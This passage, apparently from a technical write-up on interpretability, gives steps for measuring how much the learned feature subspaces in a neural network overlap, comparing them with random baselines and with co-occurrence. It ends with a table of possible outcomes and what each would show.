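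4. Compare the whole distribution with that of random subspaces of the same N and k. The closest two random planes typically have a worst overlap of about 0.11, compared with 0.022 in the algebraic arrangement. A dictionary trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model is a useful second baseline, because it reveals any overlap that the training method causes.
5. Weight the overlaps by how often features occur together. On a large sample of text, average the total overlap over all pairs that are active on the same input. This gives each pair a weight equal to its frequency, without estimating billions of frequencies separately. Then repeat the calculation after randomly swapping the subspaces of features with similar frequencies. If the average changes, the arrangement depends on which features occur together.
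6. Check whether interference helps. Estimate the values z_i by fitting all active blocks jointly, and calculate the error e_i = U_i^T x − z_i. If the average of z_i·e_i is clearly positive, the interference reinforces the feature.
7. Where the weights of a later layer identify a reader B_i for feature i, scale it so that B_i^T U_i is the identity, and repeat steps 2 to 6 with B_i^T U_j in place of U_i^T U_j.

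| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The average and the closest pairs both match random subspaces | No sign that training arranges the subspaces. Limits for random placement apply. |
| The closest pairs overlap much less than random ones | Training spaces the subspaces evenly, so the packing bounds describe the model well. |
| The average is clearly above the random value | The subspaces crowd into part of the stream. The effective width d_eff should replace d. |
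| A few pairs overlap almost completely | The two blocks duplicate one feature if they are active together with matching values. If they are never active together, two features share the space. |
| Some pairs are nearly orthogonal but almost always active together | One feature may be split across two blocks, so N is too large and k too small. |
| Weighting by co-occurrence lowers the average below the shuffled value | The model keeps features apart when they occur together. Real interference is lower than the bounds suggest. |
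| Weighting raises the average, and z_i·e_i is positive | Correlated features reinforce one another. The bounds apply between groups of related features. |
| Weighting raises the average, and z_i·e_i is near zero or negative | Overlap harms projection readout. If interference is low with the model's own readers, the model avoids the harm by reading along other directions. |
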